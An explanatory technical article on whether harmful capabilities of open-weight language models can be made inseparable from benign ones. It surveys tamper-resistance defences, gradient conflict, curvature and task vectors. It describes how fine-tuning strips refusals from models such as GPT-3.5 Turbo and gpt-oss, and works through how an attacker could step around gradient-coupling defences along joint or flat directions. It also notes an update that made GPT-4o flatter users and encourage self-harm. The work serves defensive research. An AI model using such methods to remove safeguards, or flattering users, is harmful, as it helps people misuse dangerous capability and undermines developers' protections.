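# Can harmful and benign capabilities be made inseparable inside one network?

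## What it would mean for two capabilities to be inseparable

A large language model is a neural network that uses a single set of numbers, learned from text, to write code, translate, summarise papers and answer questions about biology. Some of what it can do would help a person cause serious harm, and anyone with a copy of the numbers can strengthen those abilities with further training. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed models that resist such retraining. Later researchers went further and tried to link the harmful abilities to the rest, so that training the model toward harm would also ruin its general usefulness. It is not yet known whether this link can hold against someone who knows about it and adapts their training to it.

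Suppose a laboratory publishes a biology model that should help people develop vaccines but not biological weapons. In vaccine work, it might suggest which part of a virus to show the immune system or work out why an experiment failed. Both vaccine and weapons work draw on knowledge of how pathogens behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term dual-use science for research like this, which people can apply for benefit or misuse for harm.

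### One set of weights for every task

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on its examples, without anyone assigning particular weights to particular subjects, such as vaccines or weapons.

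The loss is a number that says how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the average error in predicting the next piece of text. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

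Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step computed from one kind of example can change weights that other tasks also rely on, which is why capabilities can interfere with each other. In a mild form of this interference, developers can unintentionally erode a model's safety behaviour by training it further on ordinary, harmless data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

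Developers first pre-train a model on a vast amount of text, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning then applies the same update rule to the finished model using far fewer examples, and it costs far less. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

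That experiment went through OpenAI's paid service, where the company could in principle watch and intervene. No one can do that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can delete any filter that came with the model, continue training it on data of their choice, and pass the result on. The developer can't take the release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Any protection that a developer wants an open-weight model to keep therefore has to be built into the weights.

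### Willingness and capability

The biology model might decline a dangerous question because it can't answer it (a lack of capability) or because it can but refuses (a lack of willingness).

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how far a model's refusals can be separated from its capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released model scored 0.0 on a test of long written answers about biological risk because it refused. They then trained a copy to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Further training aimed at biology took the model past the human expert baseline on the same biological risk test, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace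 and colleagues attribute the overall gains partly to the missing refusals and partly to real improvement in biology. Nobody could have predicted the size of either contribution from the original score of zero.

Much of the evidence on tampering measures only a model's willingness to answer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for open-weight models, grades answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each response from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A detailed, confident and wrong answer can therefore score well. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge more directly by tracking accuracy on a question set about hazardous biology. Looking inside the model may also help distinguish missing knowledge from unwillingness. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of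 Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal signals behind "I don't know" and "I won't", and found a shared component for declining along with components specific to each reason.

The distinction matters for any defence that tries to make a model damage itself when an attacker makes it harmful. If the biology model can already help with a weapon but refuses, the attacker has to remove the refusal. If it never learned how to help, the attacker has to train it on the missing knowledge. A defence might make one of these hard without affecting the other.

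### The joint success condition

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a study of fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, define two losses. Harmful loss, here $L_H$, is the model's average prediction error on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. Benign loss, here $L_B$, is its average error on tasks that measure general ability. An attacker succeeds on finding one setting of the weights for which

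$$L_H(\theta) \le \tau_H \quad \text{and} \quad L_B(\theta) \le \tau_B$$

where $\tau_H$ and $\tau_B$ are thresholds for "harmful enough" and "still capable enough". A defence wins by blocking either inequality. Of the fifteen methods that Zloczower and colleagues survey, twelve mainly try to keep harmful loss high. The other three let it fall and try to make benign loss rise with it.

An attacker who still has the original download for ordinary work also needs the retrained model to keep its general abilities, because harmful tasks draw on them. A biology model that agrees to every request but can no longer follow an argument, keep track of quantities or notice a contradiction can't help build a weapon. It would meet the first inequality by producing text that resembles the harmful answers in the test set, but it would be useless in practice. Other damage, such as forgetting how to write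 sonnets, doesn't matter to the attacker. So $L_B$ has to measure the abilities that the harmful task needs, and an average over all benign tasks is only a stand-in for that.

Hossain and colleagues apply the condition by counting only tampered models whose score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning, is at most 10% below the untouched model's. They concede that a real attack might not always need to meet this limit. They impose it mainly because some models otherwise score as very harmful on StrongREJECT even though their abilities are severely degraded. They also checked whether MMLU-Pro is a good proxy for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases.

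Relaxing the limit $\tau_B$ from 10% to 20% raised the worst harmfulness scores, sharply for two of the smaller models. Whether harm and usefulness count as inseparable in a given model can therefore depend on the choice of $\tau_B$, because an attacker who will accept a somewhat less capable assistant has more options.

### Local, within a budget, global

From here on, "inseparable" means that a *gain* in harmful capability comes with a *loss* of benign capability, which is the link defenders try to build. This differs from the everyday sense, in which two skills are inseparable if learning one also teaches the other. If vaccine expertise brought weapons expertise with it in that way, the attacker would be better off, because a good vaccine model would already be most of the way to meeting both inequalities. The link defenders want comes in three strengths.

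Local inseparability concerns a single step. At the released weights $\theta_0$, a small plain step toward harm makes the model worse at benign tasks:

$$L_B\big(\theta_0 - \eta \nabla L_H(\theta_0)\big) > L_B(\theta_0)$$

A developer can check this before release by computing two gradients. The check covers only one setting of the network's weights and one way of changing them, and an attacker may change them in another way.

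Let $R(\theta_0, C)$ be all the weight settings that an attacker can reach from the released model with a budget $C$ of computation, data and skill, using any training method. The two capabilities are inseparable within that budget if no setting in $R(\theta_0, C)$ satisfies both inequalities. Rosati and colleagues use a version of this definition when they measure a defence by how many training steps it takes to make a model harmful without degrading its original performance.

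Global inseparability drops the budget. No setting of the weights whatever, reachable or not, satisfies both inequalities.

Global inseparability would imply inseparability within any budget, but local inseparability implies neither. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) draws a similar but not identical distinction. It calls a model's resistance strong if harmful training never pushes the model past a set level of harmfulness, however long the training runs, and weak if reaching that level takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Even strong resistance only describes where training leads from one starting point, so it is weaker than a claim about all possible weights.

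The global version looks very hard to defend for networks of any size. One setting of the weights that has both capabilities refutes it, and such a setting is usually easy to find. Developers tend to build a protected model by retraining an ordinary one, which changes the weights but not the range of values they could take. If the ordinary model had the dangerous knowledge and kept its abilities once someone removed its refusals, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's tests, then the resulting weights are a setting that has both. More generally, questions about vaccines and questions about weapons are different inputs, and it is logically possible for one function to answer both well, as human experts do.

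So the serious dispute is over how large an attacker's budget a defence should withstand. Henderson and colleagues suggested a natural ceiling, the point at which an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the released model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker just below that ceiling, who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Many published defences are designed for much smaller budgets. Casper and colleagues observe that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and a practical defence can at most make the work sufficiently burdensome.

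### Ruin for one kind of training, freedom for the other

A model that broke under any further training would be easy to protect but of little use to most people who download it, so defenders want to hinder only harmful training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) states the aim as making a model harder to fine-tune toward a target task, in this case harmful behaviour, while preserving its general capabilities and its ability to adapt to benign tasks. A vaccine laboratory should be able to train the biology model on its own data and get a better vaccine model, in about the time it would take with an unprotected one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists this "trainability" as an optional condition, since a model without it would still be safe. It also gives a practical reason to want trainability, which is that people with no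 bad intentions will work on removing a defence that blocks harmless training.

The update rule depends only on the examples and the loss, not on the purpose of the training, so any asymmetry has to come from differences between harmful and benign data. These differences may be large in crude cases but small in biology. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous capability can arise as a by-product of training on benign subjects such as general science. If the protected model can still learn ordinary virology, an attacker can use the same kind of training to build dangerous capability.

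Two strategies follow, and they make opposite assumptions about how much the capabilities overlap inside the network. The first binds them together. Wang and colleagues, for example, train a model so that its harmful and benign gradients point in opposing directions. Binding requires overlap. If help with weapons depended on one group of weights and help with vaccines on another, an attacker could change the first group without affecting $L_B$. Overlap is not enough, because the changes that improve help with weapons must also make help with vaccines worse. When two skills rely on the same facts, improving one would probably improve the other by default, so the defender has to reverse that relation.

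The second strategy keeps the capabilities apart, most simply by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It assumes that vaccine work needs little of what weapons work needs, so a model can be good at the first without knowing the second. An attacker who then teaches the model the missing subject doesn't damage what it already knows and may end up with both capabilities, so the protection depends on how hard the teaching is. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples can be ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some beneficial capability. Casper and colleagues leave open whether this can work where dangerous and useful knowledge are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems. If the two capabilities share few weights, that favours keeping them apart over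 binding them. Heavy sharing makes clean removal harder, but it helps the binding strategy only if a defender can use the shared weights to obstruct an attacker and keep that obstruction in place after release.

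## What opposed gradients can and cannot guarantee

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, have long tried to remove interference, where an update that helps one task damages another. A defender who wants to bind harmful capability to benign capability is trying to create this interference on purpose. The theory of how to remove it therefore gives a first estimate of how much work an attacker would need to undo such a binding.

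### Conflict, and when it blocks progress

Write $g_H$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of harmful and benign loss at the current weights. A small plain step toward harm changes benign loss by about

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_H) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_H \cdot g_B$$

The dot product $g_H \cdot g_B$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative. A plain gradient step toward harm then raises benign loss, which is all that local inseparability requires, but other steps toward harm may not raise it.

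Multi-task researchers therefore use a stricter definition of being stuck, one that covers every possible step from that point. A setting of the weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting does better on one task without doing worse on another. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, define the local counterpart, Pareto stationarity, for shared weights. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the tasks' gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to one, is zero. Every Pareto optimal point is stationary, but a stationary point may be far from optimal. With two tasks, the average can be zero only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero.

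Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero, some small step improves both tasks. Désidéri (2012) proved the general result for any number of tasks in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*. For two tasks, the weighted averages $\alpha g_H + (1-\alpha) g_B$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, form the line segment joining the tips of the two gradients. Let $p$ be the point on that segment nearest the origin. If $p$ is not zero, the whole segment lies on or beyond the plane through $p$ perpendicular to $p$, so $g_H \cdot p$ and $g_B \cdot p$ are both at least $\|p\|^2$. A small enough step along $-p$ therefore lowers both losses.

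*Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) shows that gradient descent on several smooth losses has the same worst-case rates of convergence as gradient descent on one, so the attacker doesn't face a slower rate for pursuing two goals. Without further assumptions, though, these rates are for convergence to a stationary point, which may be poor for both tasks.

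### What a given angle costs the attacker

Suppose the harmful gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the benign gradient is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is $-0.8$. A plain gradient step on the harmful loss moves along $(-1, 0)$, which lowers harmful loss at a rate of 1 and raises benign loss at a rate of 0.8. A developer who checked only this step would probably think the model was well protected.

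Yet the direction $(-0.2, -0.6)$ lowers both losses. Harmful loss changes at a rate of $1 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$, and benign loss at $(-0.8)(-0.2) + (0.6)(-0.6) = -0.2$. Désidéri's construction gives the same direction. The point nearest the origin on the segment between the two gradients is the midpoint, $(0.1, 0.3)$, and the step goes the opposite way. According to *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization*, the method often produces equal rates by construction.

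How close to $-1$ would the defender have to push the cosine? The answer that follows is a short derivation from the definitions, not a finding of the papers above. Let both gradients have length 1 and cosine $c$, and look for a direction $u$, also of length 1, along which both losses fall at a rate of at least $r$. Adding the two requirements gives

$$2r \le -u \cdot (g_H + g_B) \le \|g_H + g_B\| = \sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

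so $r$ can be at most $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, and the direction opposite to $g_H + g_B$ achieves this. An attacker who cared only about harm would progress at a rate of 1, so $1/r$ is the slowdown that the coupling imposes. If the gradients differ in length, the same formula holds with each rate expressed as a share of the fastest rate for that loss alone.

| Cosine | Angle | Best joint rate | Slowdown | Harmful rate with benign loss held level |
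|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 1 |
| −0.8 | 143° | 0.32 | 3 times | 0.6 |
| −0.99 | 172° | 0.07 | 14 times | 0.14 |
| −0.9998 | 179° | 0.01 | 100 times | 0.02 |
| −1 | 180° | 0 | no joint progress | 0 |

The last column, $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, is for an attacker who starts with good benign abilities and only wants to keep them. This case is closer to the joint success condition, and the slowdown is even smaller, about 7 times instead of 14 at a cosine of $-0.99$.

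Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning cost tens of dollars, so a fourteenfold slowdown raises the cost to only hundreds of dollars. To slow an attacker by a factor of $k$, the defender needs a cosine of $-1 + 2/k^2$ between the two gradients. Even a hundredfold slowdown requires gradients with billions of coordinates to be within about one degree of exactly opposite.

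All of this holds only to first order, for small steps from one point, because both gradients change as the weights move. The gradients might cancel after a short distance along the joint direction, which would favour the defender. Or the opposition might fade after a few steps, and the slowdown with it. To multiply the work a whole attack takes, a defender has to keep the cosine near $-1$ along every route the attacker might take. That is a demanding requirement for a method such as Wang and colleagues' SEAM, whose training loss includes this cosine. The angle between the gradients also depends on the coordinates used for the weights, so it isn't a fixed property of what the model can do.

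### Gradient surgery and the plain weighted sum

Yu and colleagues argued that conflicting gradients are harmful only when one is much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply along them. They called these three conditions the "tragic triad". The longer gradient dominates the average. Because of the curvature, the step also helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than the gradients predict.

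Their remedy, PCGrad, leaves gradients alone unless the cosine is negative. When it is, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_H' = g_H - \frac{g_H \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

In the worked example this gives $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is at right angles to the benign gradient. A step against it leaves benign loss unchanged to first order and reduces harmful loss at a rate of 0.6 per unit of distance, as in the table. PCGrad also corrects the other gradient in the same way, then adds the two results. For convex losses with suitably smooth gradients and a small enough step, Yu and colleagues proved that the method converges either to the lowest total loss or to a point where the cosine is exactly $-1$. They expected the second outcome to be rare in practice because training estimates each gradient from a random sample, and the noise makes exact opposition unlikely.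 However, they noted that progress could be slow when the cosine is near $-1$. In their reinforcement learning experiments, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the method improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

Attackers probably don't need specialised tools of this kind. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They compared five specialised methods, including PCGrad and Désidéri's, with a fixed weighted sum of the two losses, varying the weights to find the best available trade-offs. The specialised methods matched these trade-offs but did not improve on them. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that even an unweighted sum with ordinary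 regularisation (standard measures against overfitting) matched or beat the specialised methods on image and reinforcement learning benchmarks.

Xin and colleagues attribute much of the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. In their experiments, changing which few learning rates they tried moved results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

The worked example makes the result less surprising. When the two gradients have equal length, the best joint direction is $-(g_H + g_B)$, which is also the gradient descent step on the sum of the two losses. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data takes roughly that step without computing the angle between the gradients.

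*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves a theoretical exception for linear networks too small for all their tasks. In these networks, weighted sums of the task losses generally can't reach every Pareto optimal point and tend to miss the balanced ones. In the paper's experiments on a real dataset, specialised methods reached balanced solutions that no weighted sum did. This would help a defender only if the attacker uses a plain weighted sum and the network is small enough to force a trade-off.

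### Conflict inside language models

Xin, Kurin and their colleagues worked mostly with small models for translation, vision and control. More recent work on language models partly supports their findings.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and coding. Training on example answers from one subject after another left average accuracy 23.1% below the starting model's, while training on all four subjects mixed together raised it by 7.4%. Training on mathematics alone had cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%. So a model that gets worse at one task while learning another may still be able to do both, and a drop in accuracy after training on one subject is weak evidence that the two capabilities are inseparable.

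The training method mattered as much as the subjects. Training on the same four subjects in sequence with reinforcement learning raised average accuracy by 24.9%. Zhu and colleagues compared the total change in weights that each subject produced. Under reinforcement learning, these changes were almost perpendicular, with cosines averaging around 0.00001. Under training on example answers, the cosines had magnitudes of 0.1 or more, and some were negative. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning reduces conflict between tasks, in experiments on merging separately trained models. If two subjects can conflict under one method and coexist under another, a defender who tests only one method learns little about the others.

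Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that plain mixing worked less well in reinforcement learning. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and general chat, and saw frequent gradient conflict. Training in sequence caused forgetting. Mixing the data left the model behind the single-subject specialists, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics didn't match the mathematics specialist. When they added instruction-following as a third domain and applied gradient surgery separately within each module of the network, the two models' average scores were 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than with plain mixing. These results weigh against Xin and Kurin's. They suggest that an attacker can sometimes do better than a plain mixture, so a defence that holds against one might still fail against better methods.

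Cai and colleagues apply their surgery module by module because conflicts tend to occur in particular modules. Conflicts between languages also concentrate in a few layers, according to *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026). If a coupling were confined to a few layers, the attacker could train the others freely, at least to first order. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much longer gradients than others without larger learning gains, so an unweighted mixture may favour a task for no good reason.

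In very high dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction back to a model's weights before safety training. The cosines over all parameters were about 0.006, even where the two were significantly correlated. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that two abilities are unrelated. These small values also suggest that a defender would have to deliberately produce a cosine of $-0.8$ or $-0.99$ across a whole model.

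Negative signs, by contrast, are common. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradient for a user's task opposed the gradient for safe behaviour in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Both *NeuronGuard* and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) use gradient surgery to keep users' fine-tuning from eroding refusals. This can work when the developer runs the training. With an open-weight model, the attacker chooses the update and can use the same surgery to keep the coupling from raising benign loss.

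### Near a benign minimum, curvature decides

Developers release a model after long training on benign tasks, so its average benign gradient is usually short. The cosine ignores length, so it is misleading at this point. If the benign gradient has length 0.001, a harmful step raises benign loss at a rate of only 0.001 per unit of distance, even with a cosine of $-1$.

At an exact minimum the benign gradient is zero, and the point counts as Pareto stationary, since a weighted average can put all its weight on the zero gradient. No step lowers benign loss from there. That is little comfort to the defender, because the attacker doesn't need benign loss to fall. It only has to stay below the threshold $\tau_B$. How quickly it rises depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

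$$L_B(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L_B(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and a benign loss of $50x^2 + 0.005y^2$. Starting from the minimum, a step of 0.1 along $x$ adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same step along $y$ adds 0.00005, which is 10,000 times less.

Now let the harmful gradient have length 1 and lie almost entirely in the sharp direction, with a component of 0.995 along $x$ and 0.1 along $y$. Lowering harmful loss by 0.1 with a plain step costs about 0.495 in benign loss. An attacker who moves along $y$ alone has to go ten times as far, but pays only 0.005, about a hundredth as much, provided the harmful gradient stays roughly constant over the longer distance. More generally, the smallest benign cost of lowering harmful loss by an amount $\Delta$ is, to leading order,

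$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\, g_H^{\top} H^{-1} g_H}$$

This formula, like the joint rate, follows from the definitions in a short derivation. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ is largest in the flattest directions, so even a small component of the harmful gradient in those directions makes the penalty low. A defender who relies on curvature must therefore keep the harmful gradient entirely out of the flat directions or make those directions sharp.

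Large language models seem to have many flat directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores hardly moved until the changes reached a certain size, and then they collapsed. These basins of stable performance were wider in larger models. The researchers also searched for worst-case directions and found some in which a very small step destroyed every ability they tested. So sharp directions of the kind a defender needs exist, but harmful training need not follow them. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on harmful examples for ten steps, its refusals collapsed while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

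That experiment tested willingness, but teaching a model dangerous facts it lacks may require larger changes. The basins also look flatter than the underlying loss because benchmarks score each answer as either right or wrong. Performance changed smoothly when measured by the probabilities the model assigned to answers.

Flat directions don't stay flat forever. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies why harmless fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities and plays the role of the Hessian near an optimum. For safe answers, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. An unrelated task may miss these directions at first, since they are so few among billions, but the gradient turns as the weights move. Under the paper's stated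 conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time $t$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it rises as $t^4$, slowly at first and then sharply.

With the roles reversed, this gives the defender some hope, because an attacker who starts along directions that are harmless to benign ability could curve into directions that damage it. But this would mostly hinder an attacker who chose a direction at the start and never reassessed it. Springer and colleagues say defences must keep updating their map of the sensitive directions during training, and an attacker who monitors benign loss can do the same. Their own map, made before fine-tuning, distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when training could change every weight, but did not do so clearly when training was restricted to low-rank changes.

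### When a network is too small for both

Gradients and Hessians describe the loss only near one setting of the weights, so they can't establish whether any setting does well on both tasks. That depends partly on the size of the network.

Hu and colleagues give the clearest case, a linear network with $k$ tasks and a shared layer of width $q$. If $q \ge k$, every task can reach its own best loss at the same time, so the set of Pareto optimal trade-offs is a single point. If $q < k$, the tasks share too few dimensions, and improving one eventually worsens another. They note that nonlinear networks also avoid the trade-off if they are wide enough.

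In translation models, languages stop interfering with each other and start helping at sizes that are small by current standards. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, studied a language pair that made up a fifth of the training data. Models with 11 million and 44 million parameters translated it much worse than models trained on that pair alone. At 176 million parameters the interference had gone, and at about 705 million the other languages helped. Similarly, when Xin and colleagues deepened their network from 120 million parameters to as many as 187 million, the whole trade-off curve shifted toward lower loss on both languages.

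*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) extended this to 8 billion parameters and 774 training runs. The penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, but interference didn't vanish. In models with 2 billion parameters, Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. *ATLAS* measured interference by how much more training a two-language model needed to match the loss of a one-language model, so the interference it found was a delay in reaching a given loss. Coupling harmful and benign capabilities could plausibly create the same kind of delay.

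One explanation for the effect of size is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a toy model in which the average squared overlap is $1/m$ for a layer of width $m$, so interference halves when the width doubles. In open-weight models, loss fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the supporting measurements of overlap come from the output layer, so they don't establish that the same mechanism operates throughout the network.

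Storage doesn't look scarce either. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore hold 3.6 gigabytes, and ten megabytes of specialist text would take up less than 0.3% of that even without compression. Models in those experiments memorised their data until they were full and only then began to generalise, so the space is already in use. Still, it seems unlikely that a model of that size would lose its general ability by making room for one more specialism. A developer could make capacity scarce by releasing a much smaller network, but that would also reduce its benign capability.

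### Why an added coupling cannot be global

When a developer retrains an ordinary model, with weights $\theta_A$, into a coupled one, with weights $\theta_0$, the network can still take the weights $\theta_A$. So if the ordinary model met the joint success condition, or would have met it once someone removed its refusals, the coupling can't be global. This is true whatever the gradients and curvature at $\theta_0$ are, even with a cosine of exactly $-1$.

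The argument doesn't apply if the ordinary model never had the dangerous knowledge. In that case, the remaining evidence is about capacity, and it makes it likely, but not certain, that a large network has room for both kinds of capability. The argument also doesn't apply directly if the developer adds a new component to the network, although anyone who holds the weights can try to remove it.

Knowing that $\theta_A$ exists gives the attacker very little information about where to find it. Its distance from $\theta_0$ is no greater than the length of the developer's own training path, but the attacker doesn't know the direction. Gradients give some guidance, and any weights that meet both inequalities will do, of which there may be very many. But the region between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_A$ may contain stationary points where every small step makes one of the losses worse. The attacker can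 accept a worse loss for a while, because only the final weights have to meet both inequalities, but may have to search for a way through.

If the developer started from a model that was already public, the attacker doesn't need to search, because they can download $\theta_A$. A coupling can protect only a capability that people can't already get from an uncoupled release. If the uncoupled weights have stayed private, the protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get from $\theta_0$ to any setting that has both capabilities.

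## What adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates shows about separability

A gradient describes one small step, but an attacker may take thousands. To study their combined effect, researchers subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights. If adding or subtracting this difference changes one skill without affecting the others, some direction in weight space separates that skill from the rest.

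### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of a pre-trained model and $\theta_t$ its weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \tau_t$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding the vectors of several tasks can give one model several skills without further training. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights the opposite way, which should make the model worse at the task than it was before fine-tuning.

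Ilharco and colleagues tried this on toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. An automatic classifier judged a thousand of the model's outputs for toxicity. To check fluency, they measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

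| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxicity vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction removed most of the toxic output and slightly reduced fluency. The second row matters more for an attacker. Training toward toxicity made more than half of the outputs toxic and hardly affected perplexity, so toxicity and fluency had no built-in link in an ordinary model. In the fifth row, training the model to do badly on toxic comments destroyed its general ability. Anyone who had tried only that method might have wrongly concluded that toxicity and fluency were inseparable.

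Subtraction has worked less well on a more recent model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Meta's Llama-2-7B could not make the model much less toxic without harming its other abilities. The vector shared a component with the vectors of unrelated tasks. After the researchers removed the part it had in common with seven other fine-tuned models, some trained on physics books or novels, subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy in reasoning and general knowledge. Toxicity and the other abilities overlapped in the weights, but the researchers could still find a direction that mostly affected toxicity.

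Most of the evidence on task vectors comes from image recognition with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match pictures to text descriptions. Ilharco and colleagues used eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite images. In the largest model, subtracting a task's vector cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding two vectors gave a model with 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. Most of the vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, with the largest exceptions between similar tasks, such as reading digits.

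### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out to explain why this arithmetic works. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no input belonging to two tasks, and let $f(x; \theta)$ be the network's output on input $x$. The network is weight disentangled for these tasks if

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

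for the coefficients $\alpha_t$ under consideration. In other words, adding the car vector changes the outputs on pictures of cars and on nothing else. A network can meet this condition and still be bad at every task, because the condition only concerns interference.

Real networks meet it approximately. For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures how far they fall short:

$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t),\; f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1 \tau_1 + \alpha_2 \tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

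For a classifier, the distance is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. If the second vector changes 3% of the predictions on the first task, and the first vector changes 5% of the predictions on the second, the error is 0.08.

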